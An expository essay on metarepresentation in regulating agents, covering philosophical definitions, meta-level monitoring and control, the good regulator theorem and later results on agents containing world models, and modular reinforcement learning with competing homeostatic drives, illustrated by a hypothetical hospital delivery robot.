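# Metarepresentation and the regulation of complex agents

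## What metarepresentation is

Metarepresentation is the capacity of a system to represent a system that itself represents things or pursues goals. Someone who thinks "my sister believes the shop is open" has a thought about another thought. Used more loosely, the word also covers control software that records how far it can rely on one of its own programs. The modelled system may be a separate agent, part of the same agent, or the whole agent. Sperber (2000), in his *Introduction* to a volume of essays on the subject, writes that the word became current in the late 1980s but that the idea is much older, since the *Port-Royal Logic*, a seventeenth-century textbook, already separates ideas of things from ideas of signs.

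Metarepresentation is relevant to regulation when an agent has several things to do at once. A regulator is a system that acts to keep some outcome within a wanted range despite disturbances, as a thermostat does for the temperature of a room. An agent with several goals contains several regulators, and each one's actions disturb the others. Its designers can settle the conflicts in advance with fixed priorities, or give the agent a model of its own parts that it can use to predict their behavior. Researchers in control theory, psychology and machine learning study when such a model is worth building and how detailed it has to be.

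### A robot with four models

A robot that delivers medicines in a hospital has to keep its battery charged, keep to a schedule and avoid hitting anyone. A planner orders the deliveries and chooses the routes, a battery manager sends the robot to its charging dock, and a safety program slows the wheels near people. Each of these is a component, meaning a part of an agent that has its own goal or does its own processing. The components interfere with each other, since a trip to the dock takes time and moving through a crowded corridor uses both time and charge.

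Such a robot could hold models of four quite different things. The figures are invented.

| Object of the model | What the model holds | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Ward 6 is 200 metres from the pharmacy, by way of a slow lift | Builders have shut the corridor |
| A component | The planner's estimates of travel time run a fifth too short on busy mornings | An update has cured the planner of its bias |
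| The whole agent | On half a battery and with a full load, the robot makes four deliveries before it must dock | The battery has aged |
| Another agent | The porter ahead is making for the lift and has not noticed the robot | The porter has noticed it and is about to step aside |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. A slow corridor and an over-optimistic planner both make the robot late, and allowing a few extra minutes fixes either problem. The last column shows the difference. Installing a better planner makes an entry about the planner false but doesn't affect the truth of an entry about the corridor. The porter can also appear in more than one row. A robot that treats him as an obstacle moving at walking pace has only a model of the world, but once it predicts his path from where he is trying to go, it has a model of an agent.

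### Representation and model

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, guides behaviour accordingly, and can be wrong. In *The Many Problems of Representation*, the psychologists Dienes and Perner distinguish a representation's target (what it is about), its content (how it presents the target) and its vehicle (the physical medium that carries it). For the robot's battery reading, the target is the charge in the battery, the content is "60 per cent", and the vehicle is a pattern of voltages in a memory chip. Error is possible because the target and content are distinct, so the reading can stay at 60 when the charge has dropped to 40.

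The possibility of error is an important part of this definition. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan describes the received view in philosophy, on which the possibility of error distinguishes mental representations from things like tree rings and smoke. Rings indicate a tree's age and smoke indicates fire, but neither can misrepresent.

What gives a state its content is disputed. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan hold that a state stands for what it has the function of indicating, where the function comes from a history of evolution or learning. This account allows for error. If an inner signal has the function of indicating cows, then a horse that triggers it on a dark night produces an error, much as a heart can malfunction because it has the function of pumping. If a state instead stood for whatever reliably caused it, the signal would mean "cow, or horse on a dark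 night" and could never be mistaken. Dienes and Perner regard the functional account as the leading one, though much disputed. They also apply it to artificial neural networks, holding that a pattern of activity represents a state of affairs when training has brought the two into line so that the rest of the network can do its job.

On this account, a thermostat represents temperature in a minimal sense. The bend of its metal strip stands for the room's temperature and switches the heating, and it misrepresents that temperature when the sun heats the casing. Some philosophers would require more for representation, and would add that the strip has meaning only because people built it and read it. Even if the strip does represent the temperature, the thermostat has no metarepresentation, because its one state is about a room, and a room neither represents anything nor pursues a goal.

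A model is a structured representation that a system can use to predict how something will behave. A single reading, such as "60 per cent", is a representation but not a model. A curve that relates load, distance and charge is a model, because the robot can use it to work out whether it will reach the dock.

### The strict sense

Philosophers and developmental psychologists often reserve the word for a demanding sense, a representation of a representation *as a representation*. The short formula for this, representing the representing relation, goes back to Pylyshyn's *When Is Attribution of Beliefs Justified?* (1978), which Sperber lists among the early uses of the word. The linguist Deirdre Wilson describes the structure as a higher-order representation with a lower-order one embedded in it. Sentences show this embedding clearly. Sperber's *Metarepresentations in an Evolutionary Perspective*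 gives the example "Peter thinks that Mary said that it is implausible that pigs fly", which embeds the claim that pigs fly in three layers of representation.

Embedding alone does not explain the words "as a representation". The usual authority on them is Josef Perner's 1991 account. *The Rise of the Metamind* (Suddendorf, 1997) explains that account with the example of a television. A viewer with only *primary* representations, which represent present reality, sees coloured shapes on a screen and may mistake them for the objects they resemble. *Secondary* representations, which represent the past, the future or the imaginary, let the viewer follow the characters and the story. The viewer needs metarepresentation to also understand that this is television, and so to ask whether the story is true or the acting is good.

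The same ladder applies to minds. A creature on the first rung sees what others do. On the second, it interprets their actions by what they want, intend or pretend. On the third, it grasps that these states are representations, which may be false and which someone could change. So on Perner's account, a child can understand that her brother wants an apple without metarepresentation in the strict sense. Bogdan (2015) points out in *Self Ascriptions* that the same gap exists in knowledge of one's own mind. A child may recognise her own desire from how it feels and what it is a desire for, without recognising that it is *about* something.

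Leslie sets a lower threshold for metarepresentation than Perner does. *Pretense and Representation* (Leslie, 1987) traces the capacity to pretend play, which emerges in the second year of life. In an example from Leslie (1994), a two-year-old watches her mother talk to a banana. To make sense of this, the child has to compute a structure with places for an agent (mother), an attitude (pretends), an object (the banana) and a description ("it is a telephone"). Leslie calls that structure a metarepresentation, whereas Perner would put the understanding of pretence at the second level, below metarepresentation. The disagreement is partly about words, but it changes the age at which children count as having the capacity by about two years, and a similar choice of definition can decide whether a machine counts as having it.

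False belief is the case on which both usages agree, and it gave psychologists their standard test. In the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Perner devised in the early 1980s, a child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave. Somebody moves the object while the character is away, and the experimenter asks the child where the character will look for it. A child who predicts from where the object really is names the new place. To name the old one, she has to reason from what the character believes and keep that separate from what she knows to be true. The test probes the understanding that people act on their own construal of a situation, whatever the situation really is. Lillard (2001) describes this understanding as perhaps the most important part of a theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to agents and to predict their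 behaviour from them. Sperber notes that researchers have treated the attribution of false beliefs as sufficient proof of basic metarepresentational competence, "if not necessary" proof. Failing the test doesn't show that a child lacks this competence, since she may have lost track of the story.

For the hospital robot, the equivalent would be a record that corridor B is shut and another that the porter thinks it is open. Both records are about the corridor, but their contents conflict. The robot needs the first to steer itself and the second to predict what the porter will do.

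### The broad sense

Engineers tend to define metarepresentation less strictly. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan et al., 2025) reviews 36 software architectures that keep records of their own processing, and adapts its definitions from earlier work by Ricardo Sanz and colleagues. Under these definitions, a system is cognitive if it uses models of other systems to deal with them, and metacognitive if it uses models of itself to act on itself. The self-model can be a graph of software parts or a table of statistics.

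In the broad sense, metarepresentation is modelling a system that itself represents things or pursues goals. Without that condition, the definition "a system that models other systems" would include a robot with a model of how a lift door swings. The broad sense includes the robot's record of its planner's bias and its prediction of where the porter is heading, but excludes the map and the robot's model of its own width and turning circle. The 
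model of width and turning circle is still a self-model, which is an agent's model of its own body, processing, abilities or behaviour, but Nolte and colleagues also distinguish models of the body from metacognition.

Bremer (2012), in *How Are Semantic Metarepresentations Built and Processed?*, draws a similar philosophical distinction. In his narrow sense, a metarepresentation has another representation in its content, as a quotation or a belief about a belief does. In his broader sense, it only has to be about the properties of a representation or of a faculty that represents, such as a belief that one's eyesight is reliable. "The planner's estimates run a fifth too short" fits the broader sense because it is about how well the planner represents, though it repeats no particular estimate.

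A confidence score, an internal estimate of how likely one's own judgement is to be correct, is also a metarepresentation in the broad sense but not the strict one. Suppose that the robot's camera program labels an object "wheelchair" and a second program attaches the number 0.7 to the label. The number meets the broad definition because it is about whether the label is correct, and it can be wrong about that even when the label is right. It doesn't meet the strict definition because it doesn't represent what the label claims, or that the label stands for an object. The belief that the porter wrongly thinks the corridor is open represents both what the porter thinks and that it is a thought about the corridor.

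Some engineered systems come closer to the strict sense than a score does. Nolte and colleagues imagine a household robot that plans to wash and hang out the laundry because sun is forecast. When the forecast changes, the robot checks a stored trace of its planning, finds the decisions that depended on the old forecast, and revises only those. The trace's content includes an earlier representation, so it satisfies Bremer's narrow definition. It satisfies Perner's only if the robot keeps the old forecast on record as something that turned out false, instead of overwriting it.

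The broad sense of metarepresentation has no sharp boundary. Sperber, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, warns that the notion of a metarepresentation cannot be clearer than that of a representation. If a thermostat represents the temperature of its room, then software that tracks the error in each of a building's thermostats holds metarepresentations. That seems acceptable, as long as nobody takes the label to settle how sophisticated the software is. A metarepresentation also need not concern a mind or a mechanism. Nolte and colleagues point out that an observer who represents an icon of an apple already represents a representation, without doing anything metacognitive.

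### Monitoring and control

A model can't regulate a system until something connects the two. The most widely used description of that connection comes from the study of human memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognitive processes into an object level and a meta-level, a scheme since adopted in artificial intelligence. Object-level processes deal with the world, and meta-level processes monitor and control them. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta-level. Control is the flow of instructions back down, which can start, continue, or stop an action, or alter the process that produces it. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to the two ends of a telephone handset. Speaking into one end yields no information about what is happening at the other, so control always needs monitoring as well.

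Their scheme also requires the meta-level to contain a dynamic model of the object level, something like a mental simulation. They rely on a demonstration by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby to argue that this model is necessary. The object level has no model of the meta-level.

Nelson and Narens's running example is a student preparing for an examination. She first sets what they call the norm of study, which is how well she needs to know each item, allowing for what she expects to forget before the examination. After studying an item for a while, she judges how well she has learned it. If the judgement falls short of the norm, she gives the item more time and picks a study method from a mental library, which includes an estimate of how fast each method works on that kind of material. When the judgement reaches the norm, she stops. The student is acting as a regulator in the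 sense defined above, but the quantity she keeps in range is the state of her own memory, and her only gauge of it is her judgement.

A metarepresentation may be inaccurate. Nelson and Narens treat introspective reports like a telescope under test, as an instrument whose distortions are part of what they want to understand. They add that inaccurate judgments still affect behavior. For example, a student who wrongly judges that she knows an item stops studying it.

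Three arrangements fall outside the scheme. In the first, one level sends instructions down and gets nothing back. In the second, one level has full information about the other but no influence over it, like a spy or, as Nelson and Narens suggest, a time traveller who may not alter history. In the third, the relation is symmetrical, as when two heads of department discuss their departments, and neither party is "meta" to the other. The hospital robot could easily contain the third kind. Its planner and its battery manager might each hold a model of the other and negotiate when to dock. The robot would then have metarepresentation in the broad sense but no meta-level. A supervising program that compares the planner's estimates with actual arrival times, and then orders a wider margin, would be a meta-level.

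Metacognition is the usual name for monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive processes. Researchers disagree about whether it requires metarepresentation. Nolte and colleagues include a self-model in their definition of metacognition, whereas the philosopher Joëlle Proust, in *Metacognition and Metarepresentation* (2007), argues that metacognition and metarepresentation are functionally distinct.

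### Three questions to ask of any such system

The word "metarepresentation" covers so much that saying a robot or network has it tells a reader little. With three more specific questions, a reader can compare a program that grades another program's answers with an agent that predicts an opponent's next move.

1. *What is modelled?* The answer has to name the target (a component, the whole agent, another agent) and also the property that the model captures. A model of how often the planner errs is much thinner than a model of what the planner is trying to achieve, and thinner again than one that holds the content of a particular mistaken plan.
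2. *What does the model regulate?* Some outcome should stay closer to its wanted range because the model is in use: arrival times, the charge in the battery, the distance from people. A model that nothing consults is in the position of the time traveller, however accurate it may be.
3. *What fails without it?* The direct way to find out is ablation, which means removing or disabling one part of a system to see what that part contributed. The comparison has to be a fair one. If engineers delete the record of the planner's bias and the robot starts to run late, they have shown that the robot needed some correction. To show that it needed a model of the planner, they would also have to try a cheap substitute, such as a fixed ten minutes on every trip, and find that the substitute breaks down where the model does not, for instance when the planner's errors change with the time of day.

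## The good regulator theorem and whether a controller must model what it controls

If good regulation always required a model, a fixed ten minutes on every trip could not work as well as a model of the planner. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, on whose demonstration Nelson and Narens relied, argued that it does. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), they observed that engineers designing controllers for things like air traffic treated model-making as optional, and they set out to prove that it is compulsory. They expected the proof to matter for biology too, because a brain that regulates its owner's survival would have to learn by forming models of its surroundings. Cognitive scientists and control theorists still cite the result, but the proof, which is about a page long, establishes much less than the title suggests.

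### The theorem and its proof

The theorem involves three variables. S is the state of the system, which the regulator can't choose. At an airport, S could be the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. R is the regulator's response, such as the control tower's instructions. Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. Each state occurs with some frequency, and a regulator is defined by p(R|S), the probability of each response in each state.

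Conant and Ashby want the outcome to vary as little as possible. They measure its variation by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and about 1.58 bits when three outcomes are equally likely. Entropy also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl net. Low entropy does not mean that the outcome is good. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, borrows the example of a thermostat that scores very well on this measure because it reliably holds a room at 350°F (177°C).

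Conant and Ashby also want the regulator to contain no needless randomness. If two responses would lead to the same outcome, a regulator that chooses between them at random is more complicated than necessary.

The proof assumes, for brevity, that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. It then runs as follows.

1. Take a regulator with the lowest possible entropy, and suppose that in some state s it sometimes makes response r₁ and sometimes r₂, which lead to different outcomes z₁ and z₂.
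2. One of these outcomes is at least as likely overall as the other. Shift a little probability towards the response that leads to it. The distribution of outcomes becomes more uneven, which always lowers its entropy. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so the supposition is false. In any given state, every response that the regulator ever makes leads to the same outcome.
3. The choice among those responses therefore makes no difference to Z. Keep one and drop the others. Doing this for every state leaves a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state, which is a function h from S to R.

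Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because the mapping h determines its actions from the system's states. They acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models in this sense, but set them aside as unnecessarily complex.

### Two examples with three states

Let S be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let R take the same three values, and let Z = (S + R) mod 3, the remainder when S + R is divided by 3. If the regulator always sets R to 0, Z equals S and has an entropy of 1.58 bits. If it follows the rule R = −S mod 3, it responds to 0 with 0, to 1 with 2 and to 2 with 1, so Z is always 0 and its entropy is zero.

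A slightly noisy version illustrates the second step of the proof. Suppose that when S = 1 the regulator responds with 2 half the time and with 1 the other half. Z is then 0 with probability 5/6 and 2 with probability 1/6, so its entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead always responds to S = 1 with the response that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy returns to zero.

Now change one thing and let Z = R, so that the system has no influence on the outcome.

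| How the outcome arises | Regulator's rule | Entropy of Z (bits) | Information in R about S (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = (S + R) mod 3 | Always 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Z = (S + R) mod 3 | −S mod 3 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Z = R | Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z = R | Copy S | 1.58 | 1.58 |

With Z = R, either constant rule regulates perfectly while carrying no information about S, and a regulator that copies the system does as badly as any regulator can. Each constant rule is still a function from S to R, because a function may assign the same value to every input. The theorem therefore holds in this example, even though the best regulator is nothing like a model of the system.

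### What the critics found

Harwood draws the same conclusion from the constant rule. He writes that, on a generous reading, depending on the system in a fixed way is necessary for modelling it but not sufficient. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the rule "R = S" would count as a model of any system, however complex. He also found that the proof rests on an unstated assumption that the regulator receives the state S directly, although the original paper's general discussion has it receive information about disturbances by some route. A regulator that already has the state does not need to reconstruct it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original paper fails even on its own definition of a model, because its proof covers only some good regulators. They credit John Baez with noticing this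 in a 2016 blog post.

Some working regulators also have no apparent model in them, such as an ordinary room thermostat. A commenter on Harwood's post points out that it measures the outcome, the temperature of the room, and reacts to that, without measuring S, which here would be the weather and the draughts. Conant and Ashby knew about such *error-controlled* regulators and thought them primitive, because the temperature has to go wrong before they act, so some variation always remains. They preferred regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance. In their example, when icy air blows past a cow, nerves in its skin register the cold, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. Still, a thermostat keeps a house comfortable, and a theorem about the best possible regulators doesn't show that adequate ones need a model.

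Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles provide a similar example involving movement. One of them has a light sensor on each side, each wired to the motor of the opposite wheel. A lamp on the left excites the left sensor more, so the right wheel spins faster and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. It keeps the lamp ahead of it without a map, a memory or any estimate of where the lamp is. Virgo and colleagues cite these vehicles among the many examples from artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in artificial systems, that seem to contradict Conant and Ashby.

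The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a more rigorous form of the idea, the *internal model principle*, in 1976. Roughly, if a controller completely cancels every disturbance of some kind, and still does so when the properties of the controlled system change slightly, it must contain a mechanism that could itself generate disturbances of that kind. For example, to cancel a constant draught exactly, a heating controller needs an accumulator that keeps supplying constant heat after the error has gone. The principle establishes that a model is necessary, but only for a narrow class of controllers. The model is of the disturbance, and may be as simple as one stored number.

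### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth looked for conditions under which a regulator must build a model inside itself. In his version, information arrives in two batches. The regulator keeps a summary of the first, and the second determines which problem it has to solve. Suppose the hospital robot inspects the lifts and corridors at seven and learns at nine which ward needs medicine. It has to remember whatever might matter for any ward. If it served only one ward, it would need to remember only whether that ward's lift was working.

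Wentworth proves that the summary must be equivalent to a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's states given the earlier batch. The proof requires the regulator to make optimal decisions, receive its information in stages, and store as little as it can. The later problems must also be varied enough that any two different posteriors call for different choices in at least one of them. These conditions are demanding, but they show that the regulator needs a model because it must select what to store before it receives the later problem, and it can't store everything.

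Virgo and colleagues drop the demand for optimality and relax what counts as having a model. They describe an agent and its environment as two coupled machines that change in discrete steps without randomness. An observer picks a *good set* of joint states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a collection of joint states that the pair never leaves once it has entered. The observer can then use this collection to attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in internal state x, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that the collection pairs with x.

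A simple example with invented figures illustrates these beliefs. A room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat switches the heating on when its sensor reads 20 or below, switches it off at 24 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it was. While the heating is on, the observer attributes to the thermostat the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees. While it is off, the attributed belief is that the room is between 21 and 24.

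Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always update consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state of the environment that the old belief and the new evidence allow. It may also include others, and they describe this as forgetting. If the heating is on and the sensor reads 22, a careful reasoner would conclude that the room is at 22 degrees, but the thermostat just stays on, so its attributed belief is again the whole range from 20 to 23.

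The theorem covers every regulator that meets the definition, so some of the models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which works simply by being there. It has only one internal state, so its attributed belief never changes, however complicated the door is. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs about a case shift with every clue, and expect many systems, including Braitenberg's vehicles, to fall between the two. Because the observer chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is and which collection of states to use, two observers can attribute different beliefs to the same machine. Virgo and colleagues maintain that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are still real properties of the system. Unlike Conant and Ashby, however, they do not conclude that an engineer should always start by building a model.

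### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

An agent that can reach many different goals offers stronger evidence of a model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) dismiss the 1970 theorem, arguing that a deterministic rule for choosing actions is not meaningful evidence of a model. They ask instead what an outsider could learn about the world from an agent's choices alone.

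Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always knows which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities that govern the environment never change. The agent takes a goal as its input and acts without randomness. A goal has *depth* n if it consists of up to n sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Then the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

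|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose P is the chance that pressing a button brings the robot a lift straight away. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can raise its arm and then get at most k lifts from N presses, or flash its lamp and then get more than k. Its first action commits it to one of the two. Flashing the lamp is the better bet when k is small, and raising the arm is better when k is large. The experimenter increases k until the robot switches. A good agent switches near the median number of lifts, which is close to N × P, so the experimenter can estimate P by dividing the switching point by N, without counting any lifts.

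Each press adds two sub-goals and the opening action adds one, so N presses make a goal of depth 2N + 1. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.105 at depth 51 (25 presses) and about 0.053 at depth 201 (100 presses), so quadrupling the presses halves the bound. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every value of P. With 25 presses, a robot with a failure rate of δ = 0.1 can only switch at 12 or 13, which puts the estimate within 0.02 of the true value.

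The bound is less informative for rare events. If P = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.021, or twice the probability itself, so an agent can be competent in this sense and have learned nothing about such events.

For goals of depth 1 the formula divides by zero, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other method would do better. If every goal concerns only the next state, the agent needs to know which action is best but not how good it is. Suppose that two buttons each bring the lift with the same probability. A robot that always presses the left one is optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so its choices reveal nothing about P. The constant regulator in the Z = R example is similar. The probabilities themselves affect what the agent should do only when it must weigh sequences of steps against one another.

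Richens and colleagues also tried the extraction on artificial agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant that the theorem gave no useful guarantee. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from data, so the experiment tests the extraction procedure, not whether agents built without a model acquire one. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

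### Average performance and hidden states

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) relaxes the assumptions that real agents are most likely to break. The agent may act at random, need only do well on average over a set of test goals, and need not observe the full state of its environment.

Each test is a bet for or against some event. If the event has probability p, the margin of the bet is m = |p − ½|. Suppose an agent chooses the worse side with probability w. Its *regret*, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it forgoes, is then w × 4m/(1 + 2m). If regret is low, w must therefore be small unless the bet is nearly a coin toss. For example, if every event has a probability of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, an agent with an average regret of 0.05 chooses the worse side with an average probability of at most 0.075.

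When the agent observes everything, these bets again yield the environment's transition probabilities. Part of the error bound shrinks as the number of attempts grows, as it does for Richens and colleagues. Another part is proportional to the average regret and remains however long the goals become, because the agent isn't required to be competent at every goal.

When the agent can't observe everything, Nayebi's theorem is about memory. Suppose the robot stands in front of a closed lift door. On some mornings it has heard an engineer shut the lift down, and the chance that the lift comes within a minute is 0.1. On others it has heard nothing, and the chance is 0.9. The door looks the same either way. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories has to use the same mixture of bets after both, and its regret averages at least 0.44 whatever the mixture. An agent that does better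 must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

These bets show which distinctions an agent has to draw, but not its exact probabilities. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which an event has different probabilities, both above one half, but every best bet is the same. To estimate the probabilities, one can offer the agent a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds, and repeat the offer at several odds. With K lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For example, ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005 give a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.11.

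Nayebi cites three other extensions from 2026. He says that two of them, by Khetarpal and colleagues and by Harwood and colleagues, recover models explicitly in fully observed settings, and that the third, by Cifuentes, is restricted to goals the agent can fully observe. By his account, none proves that memory is necessary under partial observation.

Two of Nayebi's corollaries concern agents with several kinds of task. The corollary on *informational modularity* divides the tests into separate families, such as bets about lifts and bets about batteries. As average regret approaches zero, the agent's memory must keep the distinctions that matter within each family. The bound on the frequency of harmful confusions is inversely proportional to a family's share of the tests, so the guarantee is weaker for rare families. With an average regret of 0.01 and margins of at least 0.25, the bound is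 0.06 for a family that makes up half the tests and 0.6 for one that makes up a twentieth. A single undivided memory that stored all the distinctions would satisfy the corollary, so it doesn't require separate modules, despite its name.

The corollary on *regime tracking* covers agents whose circumstances change without any visible sign. If two regimes call for opposite bets on the same question, and the latest observation doesn't show which regime holds, the agent can achieve low regret only if its memory differs between them. Nayebi compares a memory variable of this kind to an emotion or a bodily drive because it would persist and influence many decisions at once, but the comparison is only about function, and he makes no claim about feeling. The inequality requires the memory to differ only where the difference between regimes would reverse a confident bet, and it doesn't determine whether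 the agent has one global variable or many local ones.

### Treating the rest of the agent as an environment

All these theorems concern models of an environment, so applying them to a meta-level requires redrawing the boundary of the agent. The supervising program that widens the robot's time margins becomes the agent, and its environment includes the planner and the battery manager as well as the corridors. The mathematics allows this, and Virgo and colleagues already treat the boundary as the observer's choice. The same approach can also be used to apply the theorems to an agent built from several goal-pursuing components, though whether they then require a model depends on the details.

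The three-state examples also apply to the planner and the supervisor. If the planner's estimates are short by 0, 5 or 10 minutes, equally often, and the supervisor knows the error in advance, making every arrival punctual requires a margin equal to the error. The margin then carries full information about the error. If the planner is always ten minutes short, a fixed ten-minute margin regulates perfectly but carries no information about the error. Conant and Ashby's theorem holds in both cases, so it can't determine whether the supervisor needs a model of the planner or only a constant.

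Richens and colleagues' result is harder to transfer. A planner's error rates change as it learns, which breaks the assumption of fixed probabilities. A supervisor normally receives the planner's outputs but not its full internal state. And a supervisor that only sets the margin for the next trip has goals of depth 1, which require no model.

Nayebi's memory theorem transfers best to a supervisor that monitors a robot's planner. Suppose the planner gives the same estimate on two mornings, but on one of them it has been working from an out-of-date map. If the supervisor has to bet on whether the robot will be punctual, and the right bets are opposite, it can't do well without a record that separates the two cases. This is an argument for keeping track of a component's reliability, provided that the supervisor's tasks include such bets and the planner's errors vary enough to change which bet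 is right.

The theorems treat a planner the same way they treat a lift. They guarantee at most a set of probabilities about how the planner will behave, which counts as metarepresentation in the broad sense only because the system being regulated is a planner. Nothing in the proofs requires the supervisor to represent what the planner's estimates are about, or even that they are estimates. So Nelson and Narens's case for a model in the meta-level rests on a theorem that can be satisfied by a regulator that always responds the same way.

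Virgo and colleagues' definition also covers self-regulation, where the thing regulated is the agent itself, because the good set can consist of states of the agent, such as a safe range of body temperatures. They draw the informal corollary that every system that regulates itself well must have a model of its *environment*. For an animal that keeps warm, the attributed beliefs are about the weather and the shelter around it, and they may be as trivial as the doorstop's. The corollary does not imply that the animal has a model of its own body or processing.

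## An agent with several drives and no model of how they interact

The theorems about regulators leave open whether an agent with several goals needs any model of its own components. In 2022 and 2023, a group at Princeton University tested how well agents cope without one, using simulated agents with several bodily needs. Each need had its own learner, and a fixed rule of addition settled the conflicts between them. These agents did better than agents in which a single learner served every need. But addition can leave an agent standing still within one step of everything it could collect, a flaw that earlier work in machine learning had analysed.

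### How the values add up

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Many of these programs learn *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the program expects if it takes that action now and then carries on in some specified way. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away is worth 0.81.

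Designers of an agent with several goals usually combine the goals into one reward and train one learner on it. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead divide the agent into components, each of which learns its own Q-values from its own reward. At every step, each component sends a central arbitrator its value for each available action, and the arbitrator takes the action with the highest total.

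Suppose the hospital robot works this way and has three places it could go next. The figures are invented.

| Action | Planner's value | Battery manager's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the dock | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Deliver to ward 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Deliver to ward 3, beside the dock | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The robot goes to ward 3, which is neither component's first choice. If each component had submitted only its first choice, the arbitrator would have received one vote for the dock and one for ward 6, and no information that ward 3 suited both.

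The arbitrator has no model of the planner or the battery manager. It doesn't predict what either will do, and it keeps no record of whose values have been accurate. So this arrangement involves no metarepresentation, even in the broad sense. The values do need to be on a common scale, which the engineer sets in this design. If the battery manager's numbers were three times as large, the dock would win by 28 to 25, although nothing about the battery had changed.

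### Four needs on a grid

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this rule on a problem from biology. An animal has to keep its body water, blood sugar and temperature each near a set point, with only one body to do it. Their simulated agent lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It has an internal level for each resource, which starts at 0.5, has a set point of 5, and falls by 0.004 per step. Moving to a square raises each level by the amount of that resource there. The resources never run out, but an agent that stays beside one lets the other three levels fall. The agent sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it and has a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

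In the modular agent, each level has its own learner, a neural network that estimates Q-values. The learner's reward is the fall in *drive*, which for one need is the square of the distance from the set point. Narrowing a gap from 2 to 1.9 therefore gives a reward of 0.39, while narrowing it from 1 to 0.9 gives 0.19. This formula partly takes the place of a supervisor, because the more depleted a level is, the larger the rewards for restoring it. The total therefore tends to favour the most urgent need, even though nothing in the agent keeps track of priorities.

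The rival agent has one large network and one reward, which is the reduction in a drive that combines all four gaps. Dulberg and colleagues gave both agents the same inputs and about the same number of adjustable parameters, 1.09 million. They searched for the discount factor that worked best for the rival agent, 0.5, and used it for both.

The clearest difference was in exploration. A reinforcement learner normally has to begin by acting at random for a while, because otherwise it settles on the first tolerable habit it finds. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this initial period from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner improved as the period grew. The modular agent didn't need a long period. With one step it did as well as the best single learners or better, although 1 per cent of its actions remained random throughout. Dulberg and colleagues hypothesize that each component's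 choices help the others explore. When water is the most urgent need, the water component steers the agent through parts of the grid that the food component would not have chosen to visit, and the food component learns what is there.

They also tested what happened when conditions changed. Halfway through each agent's life, they fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The single learner's other three levels drifted from their set points with no clear recovery, while the modular agent kept its own three steady.

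Dulberg and colleagues attribute this robustness to modularity, but the two agents also use different reward formulas. The single learner's combined drive is the square root of the sum of the gaps' fourth powers, so one large gap can dominate it. Suppose the other three levels are each 1 away from their set points. If the fourth level is at its set point, reducing one of those gaps to 0.9 gives the single learner a reward of about 0.10. If the fourth level is stuck at 20, a gap of 15, the same improvement gives it less than 0.001. The matching component of the modular agent receives 0.19 in both cases. The single learner may therefore have struggled partly because its reward for closing the smaller gaps almost vanished, which a different formula might have prevented.

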